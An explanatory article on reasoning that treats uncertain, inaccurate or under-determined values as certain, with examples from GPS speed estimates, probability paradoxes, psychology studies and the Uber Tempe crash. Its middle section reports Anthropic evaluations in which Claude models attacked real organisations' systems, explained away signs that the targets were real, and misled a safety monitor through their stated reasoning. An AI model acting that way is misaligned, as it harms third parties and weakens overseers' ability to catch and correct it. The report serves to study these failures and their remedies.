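# Treating uncertain, inaccurate or under-determined values as certain in AI reasoning

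## What it means to treat an uncertain value as certain

AI systems, like most computer programs that deal with the world, work from estimates of things like where a vehicle is, what a photograph shows, or what a user wants. An estimate is a value inferred from evidence, and it may differ from the true value. A system treats an uncertain value as certain when it uses an estimate in later steps as though it could not be wrong. The conclusion can then be false even if each of those steps is logically valid, because the estimate itself may be wrong. The problem is older than AI, and one of the clearest examples comes from ordinary phone software.

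### The GPS walking experiment

Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley (2014), in *Uncertain&lt;T&gt;*, recorded the positions that a Windows Phone reported while someone walked, and computed the walker's speed once a second. They used the method they had found to be very common in apps, dividing the distance between two successive positions by the time between them. The average was 3.5 mph, close to the 3 mph of ordinary walking. But the computed speed was above 7 mph, a running pace, for 35 seconds, and at single moments it reached 30, 33 and 59 mph, all faster than the 24 mph at which Usain Bolt runs 100 metres.

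The program's arithmetic was correct, but it subtracted one GPS fix (one computed position) from the next as though both were exact. Each fix is an estimate with an error of some metres. A speed of 59 mph requires two fixes about 26 metres apart within one second. A walker covers less than a metre and a half in that time, so nearly all of the 26 metres was error.

Even accurate GPS fixes give unreliable speeds when they are taken one second apart. According to Bornholt and colleagues, smartphone GPS at its best has a 95% confidence interval of 4 metres, meaning that the true position lies within 4 metres of the fix 95% of the time. If the errors in two such fixes are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 metres. Over one second, that gives a margin of 5.7 metres per second, or 12.7 mph, which matches the interval they report for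 the speed and is about four times the walker's actual pace. If the errors were shared, with both fixes 4 metres too far north, for example, they would cancel in the subtraction. The US government's undated page *GPS Accuracy* gives a typical radius of 4.9 metres for smartphones under open sky, and lower accuracy near buildings, bridges and trees.

The Windows Phone interface gave app developers a latitude, a longitude and an error radius. Bornholt and colleagues looked at the top 100 Windows Phone apps and 100 Android apps, and found that 22% of the Windows Phone apps and 40% of the Android apps used GPS for location. Of the Windows Phone apps that did, 5% read the error radius, and only Pizza Hut's acted on it. An earlier technical report on the same work (Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley, 2013) adds that the Pizza Hut app disregarded GPS fixes when the error was increasing. Five per cent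 of 22 apps is about one app, so the survey shows that hardly any apps read the error radius, but it is too small to give a precise rate.

Both phone systems drew a circle around the user's position, but reading its radius would not have been enough to judge accuracy either. The Windows Phone circle was a 95% interval and the Android circle a 68% interval, which the researchers had to work out by reverse engineering. In their example, the less accurate fix had the smaller circle.

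A program that treats an uncertain value as certain can make wrong decisions. For example, police might issue speeding tickets from GPS readings on a road with a 60 mph limit, using software whose rule is simply "speed greater than 60". If the GPS is accurate to 4 metres, Bornholt and colleagues put the chance of a ticket for a driver doing 57 mph at 32%, from random noise alone. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 95% interval of 12.7 mph means a standard deviation (the typical size of an error) of about 6.5 mph. A false ticket needs a reading at least 3 mph too high, a little under half a standard deviation, which happens 32% of the time. By the same calculation, a driver doing 63 mph avoids a ticket 32% of the time.

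They propose instead that police issue a ticket only if the driver is very probably speeding. If the required probability is 95%, the same arithmetic gives a minimum reading of about 71 mph, assuming the police know nothing else about the car's speed. The instrument is not accurate enough to justify a lower threshold, even though this one may look lenient.

### Three different mistakes

Bornholt and colleagues sort these faults by the stage at which they occur: a program treats an estimate as a fact, computes with it so that the error grows, and then uses the result to answer a yes-or-no question. Sorting them instead by what is wrong with the value itself gives three mistakes, which occur in any kind of reasoning, numerical or not.

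One way is to take a claim as fact when the evidence supports it, perhaps strongly, but doesn't settle it. Suppose a neighbour who is usually right about such things says the pharmacy stays open until eight, so you set out at twenty to eight for medicine you need tonight, without calling first. Not calling is a mistake even if the pharmacy turns out to be open.

A reasoner can also use an inaccurate value as if it were correct. For example, an oven dial reads 180 degrees when the oven is at 200, so a cook who follows the recipe exactly still burns the bread. The oven has a definite true temperature, but the dial shows a different one and gives no sign of the difference.

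The last is treating a value as certain when the evidence doesn't determine it. Two friends share a restaurant bill of £60, and you conclude from the total alone that each of them ate £30 worth of food. Any split that adds up to £60 fits the bill equally well. Checking the total more carefully would not help, because the total is not in doubt. Settling the split would take new evidence, such as the itemised receipt.

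GPS supplies a less obvious case of this. Bornholt and colleagues show three patterns of error with the same average and the same 95% radius, and computing with them gives very different results. The radius therefore does not determine how the errors are spread, and a program that assumes a bell curve has filled in something the phone never supplied. (The check on the 32% figure makes exactly that assumption. It happens to reproduce the published number, which is some reassurance.)

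In machine learning, the corresponding gap is between the training examples and the cases a system handles later. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a map of research topics, lists as desirable the ability to notice when training data leave a classification highly underdetermined and to notify people. It applies the same idea to goals. An instruction rarely has only one possible meaning, so a system that learns what its operators want may have to keep a range of meanings open and refine that range.

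The same episode can contain more than one of these mistakes. "The user is running" was an uncertain claim based on an inaccurate position. The mistakes are still worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. An uncertain claim needs a probability, while an inaccurate value needs a better measurement, such as a thermometer reading for the oven. Neither remedy would help with the restaurant bill, because its value was under-determined.

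### Estimates, accuracy and kinds of uncertainty

A point estimate is a single number given for a quantity with no statement of how far off it may be, such as "3 mph" rather than "3 mph, give or take 12.7". The official vocabulary of measurement, the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2012), describes a measurement result as generally a measured value together with an uncertainty. It allows the value to stand alone if the uncertainty is considered negligible for some purpose. A phone that reports a latitude without an uncertainty cannot meet this condition for every app that will use the number, because whether the uncertainty is negligible depends on the use.

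Accuracy is how close a value is to the true one. It is easy to confuse with precision, which is either how closely repeated measurements agree or how finely a value is stated. A bathroom scale that shows 71.3, 71.3 and 71.4 kg for a person who weighs 68 kg is precise but inaccurate. Averaging more readings will not help, because it removes only the error that varies between readings. A finely stated value can also mislead, since six decimal places of latitude specify a position to about 11 centimetres even if the measurement was much less accurate.

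A quantity may not have a single true value. JCGM point out that the definition of a quantity always leaves some detail open, so a set of true values may fit it. For example, a steel rod is longer at 23 °C than at 20 °C, so "the length of the rod" is not one number until somebody specifies the temperature. This rarely matters for rods, but for a quantity such as "how satisfied the customer is", the incomplete definition may well account for most of the uncertainty.

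In reasoning, a probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a reasoner believes a claim, given the evidence. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.9 should consider it fair to risk $9 to win $1 by betting that it is true. Certainty is a probability of 1, and someone certain of a claim should be willing to risk any amount to win that $1. A system is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so four in five of the claims it gives a probability of 0.8 are true.

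Degrees of belief cover two sorts of uncertainty. Before a coin toss, the outcome is a matter of chance, and an ordinary observer cannot work out which way the coin will land. Once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, the outcome is fixed but the observer does not know it. The probability is one half in both cases, but in the second the observer could find out by looking. A walker's position is like the covered coin, because the walker is in one definite place and only the phone's estimate of it is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute adds a third kind, uncertainty about what known facts entail, which no observation would remove. Anyone can write down two forty-digit numbers without knowing the middle digit of their product. Nothing about that digit is left to chance and no evidence is missing, but the person has not done the calculation.

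### Error, lying and admitted ignorance

Treating an uncertain value as certain is a different error from getting the answer wrong. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a day that stays dry has not made this error, and the forecasts are well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten such days. The ticketing software, on the other hand, will sometimes correctly fine a driver who was doing 64 mph, but on grounds that would have led it to fine many innocent drivers too. Checking only whether a system's answers were right will miss this error, at least until there are enough cases to reveal it.

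Treating an uncertain value as certain is also different from lying. A liar states what he does not believe, whereas the phone displayed 59 mph because that was the result of its calculation. Suppose a chatbot's internal probability for an answer is 60%. If it presents the answer to a user as certain, it misreports its confidence. If it instead tells no one and plans a week of work that makes sense only if the answer is correct, it deceives no one but still makes the mistake of treating the answer as certain.

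A system that reports a value as unknown does much less harm than one that treats a guess as certain. The Future of Life Institute describes a method called "knows-what-it-knows" learning, in which a system keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and gives an answer when they agree. When they disagree, it returns "unclear" and asks a human. Such a system may have no more information than one that always answers, but it doesn't pass an unsupported value to the next step. This protection fails if the next program replaces the missing value with a number, for example by storing a missing reading as 0.

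### The test: would carrying the uncertainty have changed anything?

Nobody can attach a margin of error to every value, and often there is no need. Treating an uncertain value as certain matters if the system would have concluded or acted differently had it accounted for the uncertainty. For example, if a restaurant chain's branches are miles apart, an app that looks for the nearest one will nearly always pick the same branch whether the user's estimated position is off by 5 metres or 50. Its developer can therefore treat the position as exact.

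The walking app fails the test. In a 15-minute walking trial, Bornholt and colleagues found that the rule "speed greater than 7 mph" would report the user as running for 30 seconds. Requiring instead that a speed above 7 mph be more likely than not cut this to 4 seconds. They used Uncertain&lt;T&gt;, a data type that holds a range of possible values instead of one number. Mattt Thompson ported it to Swift in *Uncertain⟨T⟩* (2025). How much the uncertainty matters depends on the use, even within one app. With fixes five seconds apart instead of one, the 12.7 mph margin shrinks to about 2.5 mph, which is still too wide to tell a stroll from a brisk walk but narrow enough to rule out a sprint.

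Accounting for uncertainty can change a program's actions as well as its conclusions. The original app praised its user when the computed speed was above 4 mph and otherwise urged the user to speed up. The revised version praises the user if a speed above 4 mph is more likely than not, but it requires a 90% probability that the user is below that speed before urging them to speed up, because the designers did not want to nag people unfairly. When neither condition is met, the revised app does nothing, which was not an option in the original.

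Treating an estimate as exact can turn a small error into many wrong decisions. Bornholt and colleagues used a neural network that approximates a standard image calculation, the sharpness of the change in brightness at a pixel. Its average error was 3.4%. An edge detector then reported an edge wherever the result exceeded 0.1, and many results were close enough to 0.1 for a small error to move them across it. When the detector treated the network's single output as exact, it found every real edge, but 36% of the edges it reported were false. The researchers then trained a version that gives a spread of possible outputs, and had the detector report an edge only when its probability was above 80%. Of the edges reported this way, 99% were real, but the detector found only 71% of the edges in the images. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether missed or false edges do more harm, and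 a developer can't make that choice if the program keeps only a single number.

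## Accepting a probable belief as true

A reasoner accepts a claim when it uses the claim as a premise with probability 1, although the evidence supports a lower probability. The person who set out for the pharmacy because of what a neighbour said did this. So does a heating program that stores "nobody is home" as true because its sensor readings make that 97% likely, and then lets the house go cold.

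### Why a belief at probability 1 cannot be corrected

Acceptance obviously goes wrong when the claim is false. It also affects how the reasoner responds to later evidence, which is easier to miss. The standard method for revising a probability is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest to state in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

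Suppose a laboratory technician gives a probability of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, to the claim that a vial holds saline. A test then gives a result that is 1,000 times more likely if the vial holds something else. The new odds are 99 to 1,000, and the probability falls to 99/1,099, or about 0.09. The technician should now think the vial probably doesn't hold saline.

If the technician had started at probability 1, the odds would have been 1 to 0. Multiplying the zero by 1,000 leaves it at zero, so the probability stays at 1 after this test and any number of others like it. If a test gave a result that was impossible with saline in the vial, the formula would divide zero by zero and give no answer.

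The British statistician Dennis Lindley concluded that reasoners should reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of logic. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the general assembly of the Church of Scotland in 1650 and begged its members to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Lindley gave the example of leaving a tiny probability that the moon is made of green cheese, since someone who gave it a probability of 0 would not change their mind even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

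Even a very small doubt lets new evidence correct a mistaken belief. A technician who allowed only one chance in a million that the label was wrong would be at about even odds after two independent results as strong as the one above, and would think the label almost certainly wrong after three. Programs can break the rule by accident, because the common 32-bit format for decimal numbers cannot represent 0.99999999 and stores it as exactly 1.

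Ordinary updating by Bayes' rule also contains an acceptance of its own, because it assumes that the reasoner has become certain of the evidence. Often the evidence is itself doubtful. Imagine that you glance at a cake's label in a dim kitchen and come away 80% confident that it says "nut-free". Suppose 1% of cakes with that label contain nuts, and 40% of cakes without it do. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, which is to work out the answer both ways and weight each by how probable it is:

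P(nuts) = 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.088

Someone who accepts "the label says nut-free" gets 0.01 instead. The correct figure is nearly nine times higher, a difference that matters for a guest with an allergy. Jeffrey's rule also lets you raise or lower the 80% after a second look in better light. But the rule assumes that the glance gave you information about the cake only through the label, and it doesn't supply the 80%, which has to come from elsewhere, such as experience of how often you misread labels in the dark.

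### The lottery and the preface

A natural compromise is to accept claims only when they are very probable and to reason from them with ordinary logic. This compromise combines three principles, each of which looks harmless:

- Accept any claim whose probability is at least 0.95.
- Accept whatever follows from the accepted claims taken together.
- Never accept a contradiction.

In 1961, the American philosopher Henry Kyburg showed that a reasoner who accepts every claim above a certain probability can end up accepting claims that cannot all be true. In a fair lottery with 20 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.95 probability of losing. A reasoner who accepts any claim that is at least 0.95 probable therefore accepts, of each ticket, that it will lose. Together these claims entail that no ticket will win, but the reasoner also accepts that one will, because the rules guarantee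 it. Raising the threshold to 0.999 does not help, since the same contradiction arises with 1,000 tickets.

David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, raises the same problem without a lottery. A careful author has checked every statement in a book and accepts each one. But the author has found mistakes in every earlier book, and so writes in the preface that some errors surely remain. The statements in the book and the one in the preface cannot all be true, yet the author seems sensible to accept them all. This conflict also arises for anyone with a lot of fallible knowledge and for any large database.

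If a book makes 20 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.95, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. Someone who accepts each claim and whatever follows from them jointly therefore accepts something that is probably false. Their beliefs are still consistent, because "at least one claim is wrong" has a probability of only 0.64, below the 0.95 threshold for acceptance. With 59 such claims, that probability passes 0.95, so they must also accept that at least one claim is wrong, which contradicts their belief that all of them are true.

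In a fair lottery with 20 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.95 probability of losing, but the probability that all 20 lose is zero. If 20 claims with the same individual probabilities were either all true or all false, the probability that all were true would be 0.95. To judge how far to trust a whole set of claims, a reasoner therefore needs to know how the possible errors depend on one another as well as how probable each claim is.

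Kyburg gave up the principle about joint consequences. On his view one may accept each of the 20 claims without accepting that all of them are true. The price is that a valid argument from several accepted premises no longer guarantees an acceptable conclusion, and somebody has to check how much doubt the premises add up to. (Two premises at 0.95 can leave a conclusion as low as 0.90.)

Other philosophers still require accepted beliefs to be consistent and their joint consequences to be accepted, but deny that high probability is enough for acceptance. This fits the lottery case fairly well, since people don't throw away a ticket before the draw, however long the odds. It fits the preface case badly, because the author would have to stop accepting statements they have checked carefully.

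Hardly anyone wants to accept everything that follows from a set of beliefs taken together while also tolerating contradictions among them, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Makinson held that the author is rational despite having inconsistent beliefs, but this works only if the author never combines them all in one argument, which is in practice Kyburg's answer.

Jeffrey proposed that reasoners assign probabilities to claims instead of accepting them as true. A reasoner can then give each claim a probability of 0.95 and the whole set 0.36 without paradox. Software often does accept claims, for example by extracting facts from documents, storing each one as true and applying logical rules to them. Such a system has adopted both the threshold and the principle about joint consequences, probably without any designer deciding that it should. Errors then build up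 over several steps of inference and make the result worse.

### The case for accepting anyway

A reasoner that never accepts a probable claim as true has to keep track of a very large number of probabilities. A full account of how 20 yes-or-no claims bear on one another needs a probability for each of their 1,048,576 combinations, and 30 claims have over a billion combinations. Gilbert Harman argued on these grounds in *Change in View* (1986) that people cannot reason with probabilities throughout, and that they must accept some things fully and stop inquiring into them. Programs can work with far fewer probabilities when many of the claims are independent, but they have limits too.

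Later philosophers modified this defence to let a thinker stop treating a belief as true when circumstances call for it. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder describe belief as an automatic tendency to treat a claim as true in reasoning, which a thinker can override when the stakes are high. Julia Staffel has examined the idea that such beliefs simplify reasoning by letting a thinker ignore small chances of error, with different beliefs taken as settled in different contexts. On either account, you can reasonably assume your car is where you parked it, provided you can reconsider if you find the space empty.

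Kyburg helped turn a version of this idea into a design for AI systems. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (Loui, Feldman and Kyburg, 2013) uses the example of an agent that has found a berry. Eating it is worth 10 if the berry is good and −30 if it is bad. Leaving it is worth 0, or −10 if the agent later goes hungry. The agent knows only that between 30% and 80% of berries are good, which puts the expected value of eating between −18 and 2, and it knows nothing about its chances of going hungry, so it can't tell which choice is better. But 84% to 88% of soft berries are good, and the agent is 99.9% sure that this one is soft. If it accepts that the berry is soft, eating is worth between 3.6 and 5.2, more than leaving it could be worth.

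On their theory of probability, the agent must accept that the berry is soft before it can use the figures for soft berries. A Bayesian would object that the agent can use them while still uncertain. Even if every berry that isn't soft were bad, the chance that this one is good would be at least 0.999 × 0.84, or 0.839, and eating it would still be worth about 3.6. Accepting that the berry is soft is therefore harmless here, because keeping the uncertainty would not have changed the decision.

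Loui and colleagues let the agent accept a statement as true when its chance of error is below a limit that depends on the decision. For a bet that pays 20 to 1, the agent may not rely on statements with a 5% chance or more of being wrong, because that chance is as large as the probabilities that determine whether the bet is worth taking. The agent makes only the assumptions the decision needs, and it keeps its more cautious body of knowledge for the next decision. If no assumption within the limit settles the decision, the agent may have to suspend judgement.

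Reconsidering a claim after accepting it as true is difficult. To tell whether a new observation matters, a reasoner has to ask how likely that observation would be if the claim were false, but it accepted the claim to stop considering that possibility. It must also recover the old probability and find the conclusions that relied on the claim. Systems that can withdraw assumptions exist for this purpose. Staffel argues that restoring the exact probabilities requires the calculation that acceptance was meant to avoid, and that the available shortcuts can leave a thinker with incoherent beliefs.

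A subtler danger is that a reasoner may use the accepted claim to interpret the evidence against it. For example, someone who is sure that a colleague is joking will hear the colleague's denials as part of the joke.

### Three models that took real systems for an exercise

Something like this seems to have happened in tests of Anthropic's Claude models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes cases in which three different models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Each model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to find a piece of information hidden on another machine. Anthropic told the models in their prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The statement about internet access was false because a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had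 left a connection open.

The models therefore started from a false premise, given to them by a source they had good reason to trust. In July Anthropic called their belief that the real systems were simulated "arguably" reasonable, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It pointed out that such exercises commonly include realistic details, so a target that looks real is not clear evidence that it is. But a belief that is reasonable at first can become unreasonable as contrary evidence appears, and the three models encountered plenty of it.

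In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach a fictional company and then found a real one with nearly the same name. In all four, the model's written reasoning acknowledged at some point that the system was real. The model still continued, having accepted as true that the target was part of the exercise and that it therefore had permission.

Anthropic tested this in a longer assessment, published on 9 September, by pausing the record of one run at various points and questioning the model. Asked what it was attacking, the model gave, on average, a 47% probability that the system belonged to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% that it was built for the exercise, and 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. Yet when the researchers reran key moments, the model considered ownership or permission in its reasoning only 1.5%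 of the time. When they asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that it did not.

Early in the run, Claude Mythos 5 considered whether its surroundings were real, and noted that publishing its planned malicious software on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then argued itself back into the false belief that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the identity of the websites it visited, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. It never revisited this conclusion, and when automated security scanners installed the software, it took them for scripted actors.

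Anthropic tested how the model would have read the same evidence without that history by showing each output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, while the model's reasoning during the run had clearly treated only about 1% that way. The gap is very large, though it somewhat overstates the bias because the copies lacked the context of a simulated exercise, which is relevant evidence.

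One exchange shows a model moving towards accepting a probable belief as true. The researchers paused the run and asked for the probability that the target was real, and the model answered 5%. They reminded it that it had said it would not take this step against a real target, and asked why it was proceeding. The model called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. It also argued that this step, registering an account, was not itself the harmful one. Lowering the probability that far would require evidence about 2.5 to 5 times more likely in a simulation than on the real internet, but the model had received only a question. In cases where it admitted some chance of real harm, it reverted to certainty 56% of the time when asked why it was continuing, and stopped or scaled back 7% of the time.

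The stated belief may not have driven the behaviour at all. When the researchers made the surroundings look more real at one decision point, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet kept it from publishing the software by its original route. Anthropic diagnosed recklessness as well as biased reasoning, and said it had been wrong in July to infer the models' beliefs so confidently from what they said. If recklessness was the larger part of the problem, more accurate probability estimates would not have been enough to prevent the harm.

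The stated belief did affect a monitor, a second model that Anthropic used to check the transcript for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it was given the model's reasoning and about half when researchers removed the reasoning, so it had in effect treated the belief as true too.

An internal research model, the most recent of the three, considered at length whether it was attacking a real system and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. In its reasoning, it counted 31% of the evidence from that period as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy, shown the same items one at a time, counted 66%. Much later, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack.

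Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition, for up to ten actions at a time, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays, although in July the safeguard had appeared to work. If each further set of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to have a 50% chance of stopping. If a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which of these is closer to the truth.

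A series of small misjudgements can sustain a false belief. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.99 that it is in a simulation, and each sign it sees is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one sign the probability is still 0.96, and the model would be right to go on thinking it is probably in a simulation. After four independent signs the probability is 0.28. But if the model explains away each sign and returns to 0.99 before the next, its estimate never falls below 0.96, even though each step looks reasonable on its own. The signs may not be independent, however. A thorough imitation of the internet would produce many of them at once, and each should then count for less.

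The false statement about internet access cannot be the whole explanation either. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, the model again often wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages.

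These results are not a basis for ranking the models. Anthropic warned in July that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison, although it thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence. The later replays don't support a simple ranking by age either, since Claude Opus 5, a newer model, always held back at Mythos 5's decision point but almost never did at the research model's.

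Nearly all these figures come from the company that built the models, and other language models did much of the grading. Anthropic has engaged METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, covers how far AI speeds up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this assessment as separate from the incident investigation.

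One remedy is to give a model fewer premises that can turn out false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, whereas the statement is false and the model has to work out what else might be false. However, instructions can lose their effect over later turns. In replays of the Mythos 5 run, a reminder to leave everything outside the task alone stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

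Letting the model give up the premise without failing the task also helps. Anthropic reran the research model with an added instruction that it could end the exercise without penalty if it had a valid reason to think the environment had broken down. The model then quit in every replay within four turns of finding its original target offline. In replays from the later point, where it had been debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time.

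## Chains of inference that pass on only the best guess

Reasoning usually takes several steps, and each step uses the conclusion of the one before as a premise. In best-guess inference, a reasoner passes on only the most probable conclusion from each step. The final answer can then be badly wrong even when the probabilities at each step are correct.

Suppose a courier's program reads a smudged address and gives a probability of 60% to town A and 40% to town B. A parcel for A has a 0.9 chance of arriving by Friday, but a parcel for B has only a 0.1 chance. A program that keeps only its best guess tells the customer that the chance of a Friday delivery is 90%. The correct figure weights each town's chance by how probable that town is, as Jeffrey's rule did with the cake label:

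P(Friday) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The error is the probability of the dropped alternative multiplied by the difference it would have made, or 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Dropping town B would make little or no difference if the program were 99% sure of A, or if parcels reached both towns equally fast. The reported figure can also be too low. If B had been the town with 60% probability, the program would have reported 10% when the correct figure was 42%.

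With more than two possibilities, the best guess can lead to an answer that is probably false. Suppose the address has a 40% probability of being A, 30% of being B and 30% of being C. Parcels for A go by road, and parcels for B and C go by air. The program would predict road, although air has a probability of 60%. Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* traces this to a difference between logic and probability. In logic, a single path from the axioms to a conclusion is enough to prove it, but a probabilistic inference has to combine all the relevant paths from the evidence to the hypothesis.

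### Experiments on people

Psychologists were studying this shortcut by the early 1970s, for example in *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973). The US Army had a practical interest in it because intelligence analysts work in stages. An analyst may infer the position of an enemy's striking force from reported activity, then infer the enemy's plans from that position.

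Johnson and Halpin (1974), in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, gave 18 enlisted men 24 problems in which they judged whether an unidentified division was air, armoured or mechanised, each equally likely at the start. Some problems gave information about the division itself, and others about a battalion or a company, which required one or two further inferences. The men also received the probabilities linking each level to the next. The more inferences a problem required, the more extreme their estimates were compared with the correct ones.

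Suppose each of several yes-or-no questions has the same answer as the next 80% of the time. Someone who knows the first answer can predict the second with a 0.8 probability of being right. For the third, the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, where the second term covers the cases in which two mismatches cancel out. For the fourth, it is about 0.61. A reasoner who treats each predicted answer as certain before predicting the next would still give the fourth a probability of 0.8.

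People may adjust for the uncertainty in an earlier step but use the wrong method. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, gave 22 enlisted men reports from sources of known reliability and asked for the odds on two hypotheses. One possible strategy he described was to treat a report "as if" it were perfectly reliable, which is best-guess inference in the sense used here. In another, which he called "best guess", people work out what the report would show if it were true and then adjust their estimate for the source's reliability.

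Shading the odds to allow for an unreliable source can leave most of the error in place. Suppose a true report would favour one hypothesis by 9 to 1, but the source is right only 60% of the time, and when it is wrong the truth favours the other by 9 to 1. Multiplying 9 by 0.6 gives odds of 5.4 to 1, but the correct odds are 0.58 to 0.42, or about 1.4 to 1.

The men in Johnson's experiment were generally too cautious, but they lowered their odds too slowly as the sources became less reliable, and at the lowest reliability their odds were generally too high. Johnson and Halpin report that the men's answers had an average correlation of 0.80 with one version of a multiplying rule and 0.31 with the correct rule. These results are better evidence that the men adjusted poorly for reliability than that they ignored it.

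In 1994, Murphy and Ross asked people to make predictions about things that probably belonged to one category but might belong to another. People seemed to ignore the less likely category entirely. Changing its features had no effect on their predictions, according to *Reasoning with uncertain categories* by Murphy, Chen and Ross. In *Category-based predictions*, Ross and Murphy used stories that mentioned two possible identities for an object, and found that people relied on only one of them even when the researchers emphasised the uncertainty.

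These studies inferred neglect from the absence of an effect, which is weak evidence about any individual. Murphy and Ross, in *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, introduced a way to classify single answers and found that people sometimes used more than one category. Murphy and colleagues describe a test of this kind in which participants saw coloured shapes that four children had supposedly drawn. Federico had drawn seven squares and Cyrus four. When asked who had drawn a new square, most people said Federico and put the probability at about 65%. They then predicted its colour. Federico's squares favoured one colour by four to three, but his and Cyrus's squares together favoured another.

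Only 30% of the predictions in problems like this one named the colour that was more likely overall. Of the 47 participants, 22 consistently relied on one child's drawings and 7 consistently used both. When the researchers asked a different group for the probability that each of the four children had drawn the square, the share of correct predictions rose to 87%. In a later comparison that assigned people to the two versions at random, the rise was smaller, from 34% to 69%.

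Telling people the probabilities did not have this effect. Participants who read that one child was 67% likely and another 33% likely combined the two in 32% of their answers, no more often than in the usual version of the task. Even when two children were equally likely, people based their prediction on only one of them about half the time. Murphy and colleagues suggest that working out the second probability keeps the alternative in working memory, while reading it does not. They also found that some apparently correct answers were slips, and estimate that about 25% of responses in the usual version truly combine the categories.

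People use a similar shortcut when they choose between explanations. In the experiments in *Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2026), participants most often updated by giving full weight to the model that best fitted the data. Some gave weight to several models, but often with a systematic bias. These biases frequently made people more certain whatever the data showed. Bayes' rule does not allow this, because if one result of a test would make a claim more probable, the opposite result must make it less probable. Someone who picks the best-fitting explanation after seeing the result can treat either result as support for the claim.

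### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes in detail what the software computed.

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then used the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for that label, such as following the lane, to predict where the object might go. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It treated any object labelled "other" as stationary.

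| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
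| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software treated Herzberg as a stationary object 1.5 seconds before impact and planned to steer around her. She was still walking, so by 1.2 seconds before impact the car could no longer steer clear. The software then held back from braking for one second, a delay Uber had added out of concern about false alarms. With 0.2 seconds left, the system sounded an alert and started a plan to slow the car gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

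The software could have used Herzberg's earlier positions without classifying her. An object that sensors detect at successive points across a road is moving across it, whether it is a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown. The software generated several possible paths for an object, but it based all of them on one label. The repeated changes of label were evidence that no label was reliable, yet the software treated each new one as certain.

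The lost time mattered because, at the braking limits Uber had set, a car travelling at about 44 mph needs roughly 42 metres to stop. The speeds in the NTSB's record put the car about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before impact, but only about 22 metres away at 1.2 seconds. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. Uber estimated that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). That estimate covers many changes at once, so it does not show how much keeping the history would have achieved alone.

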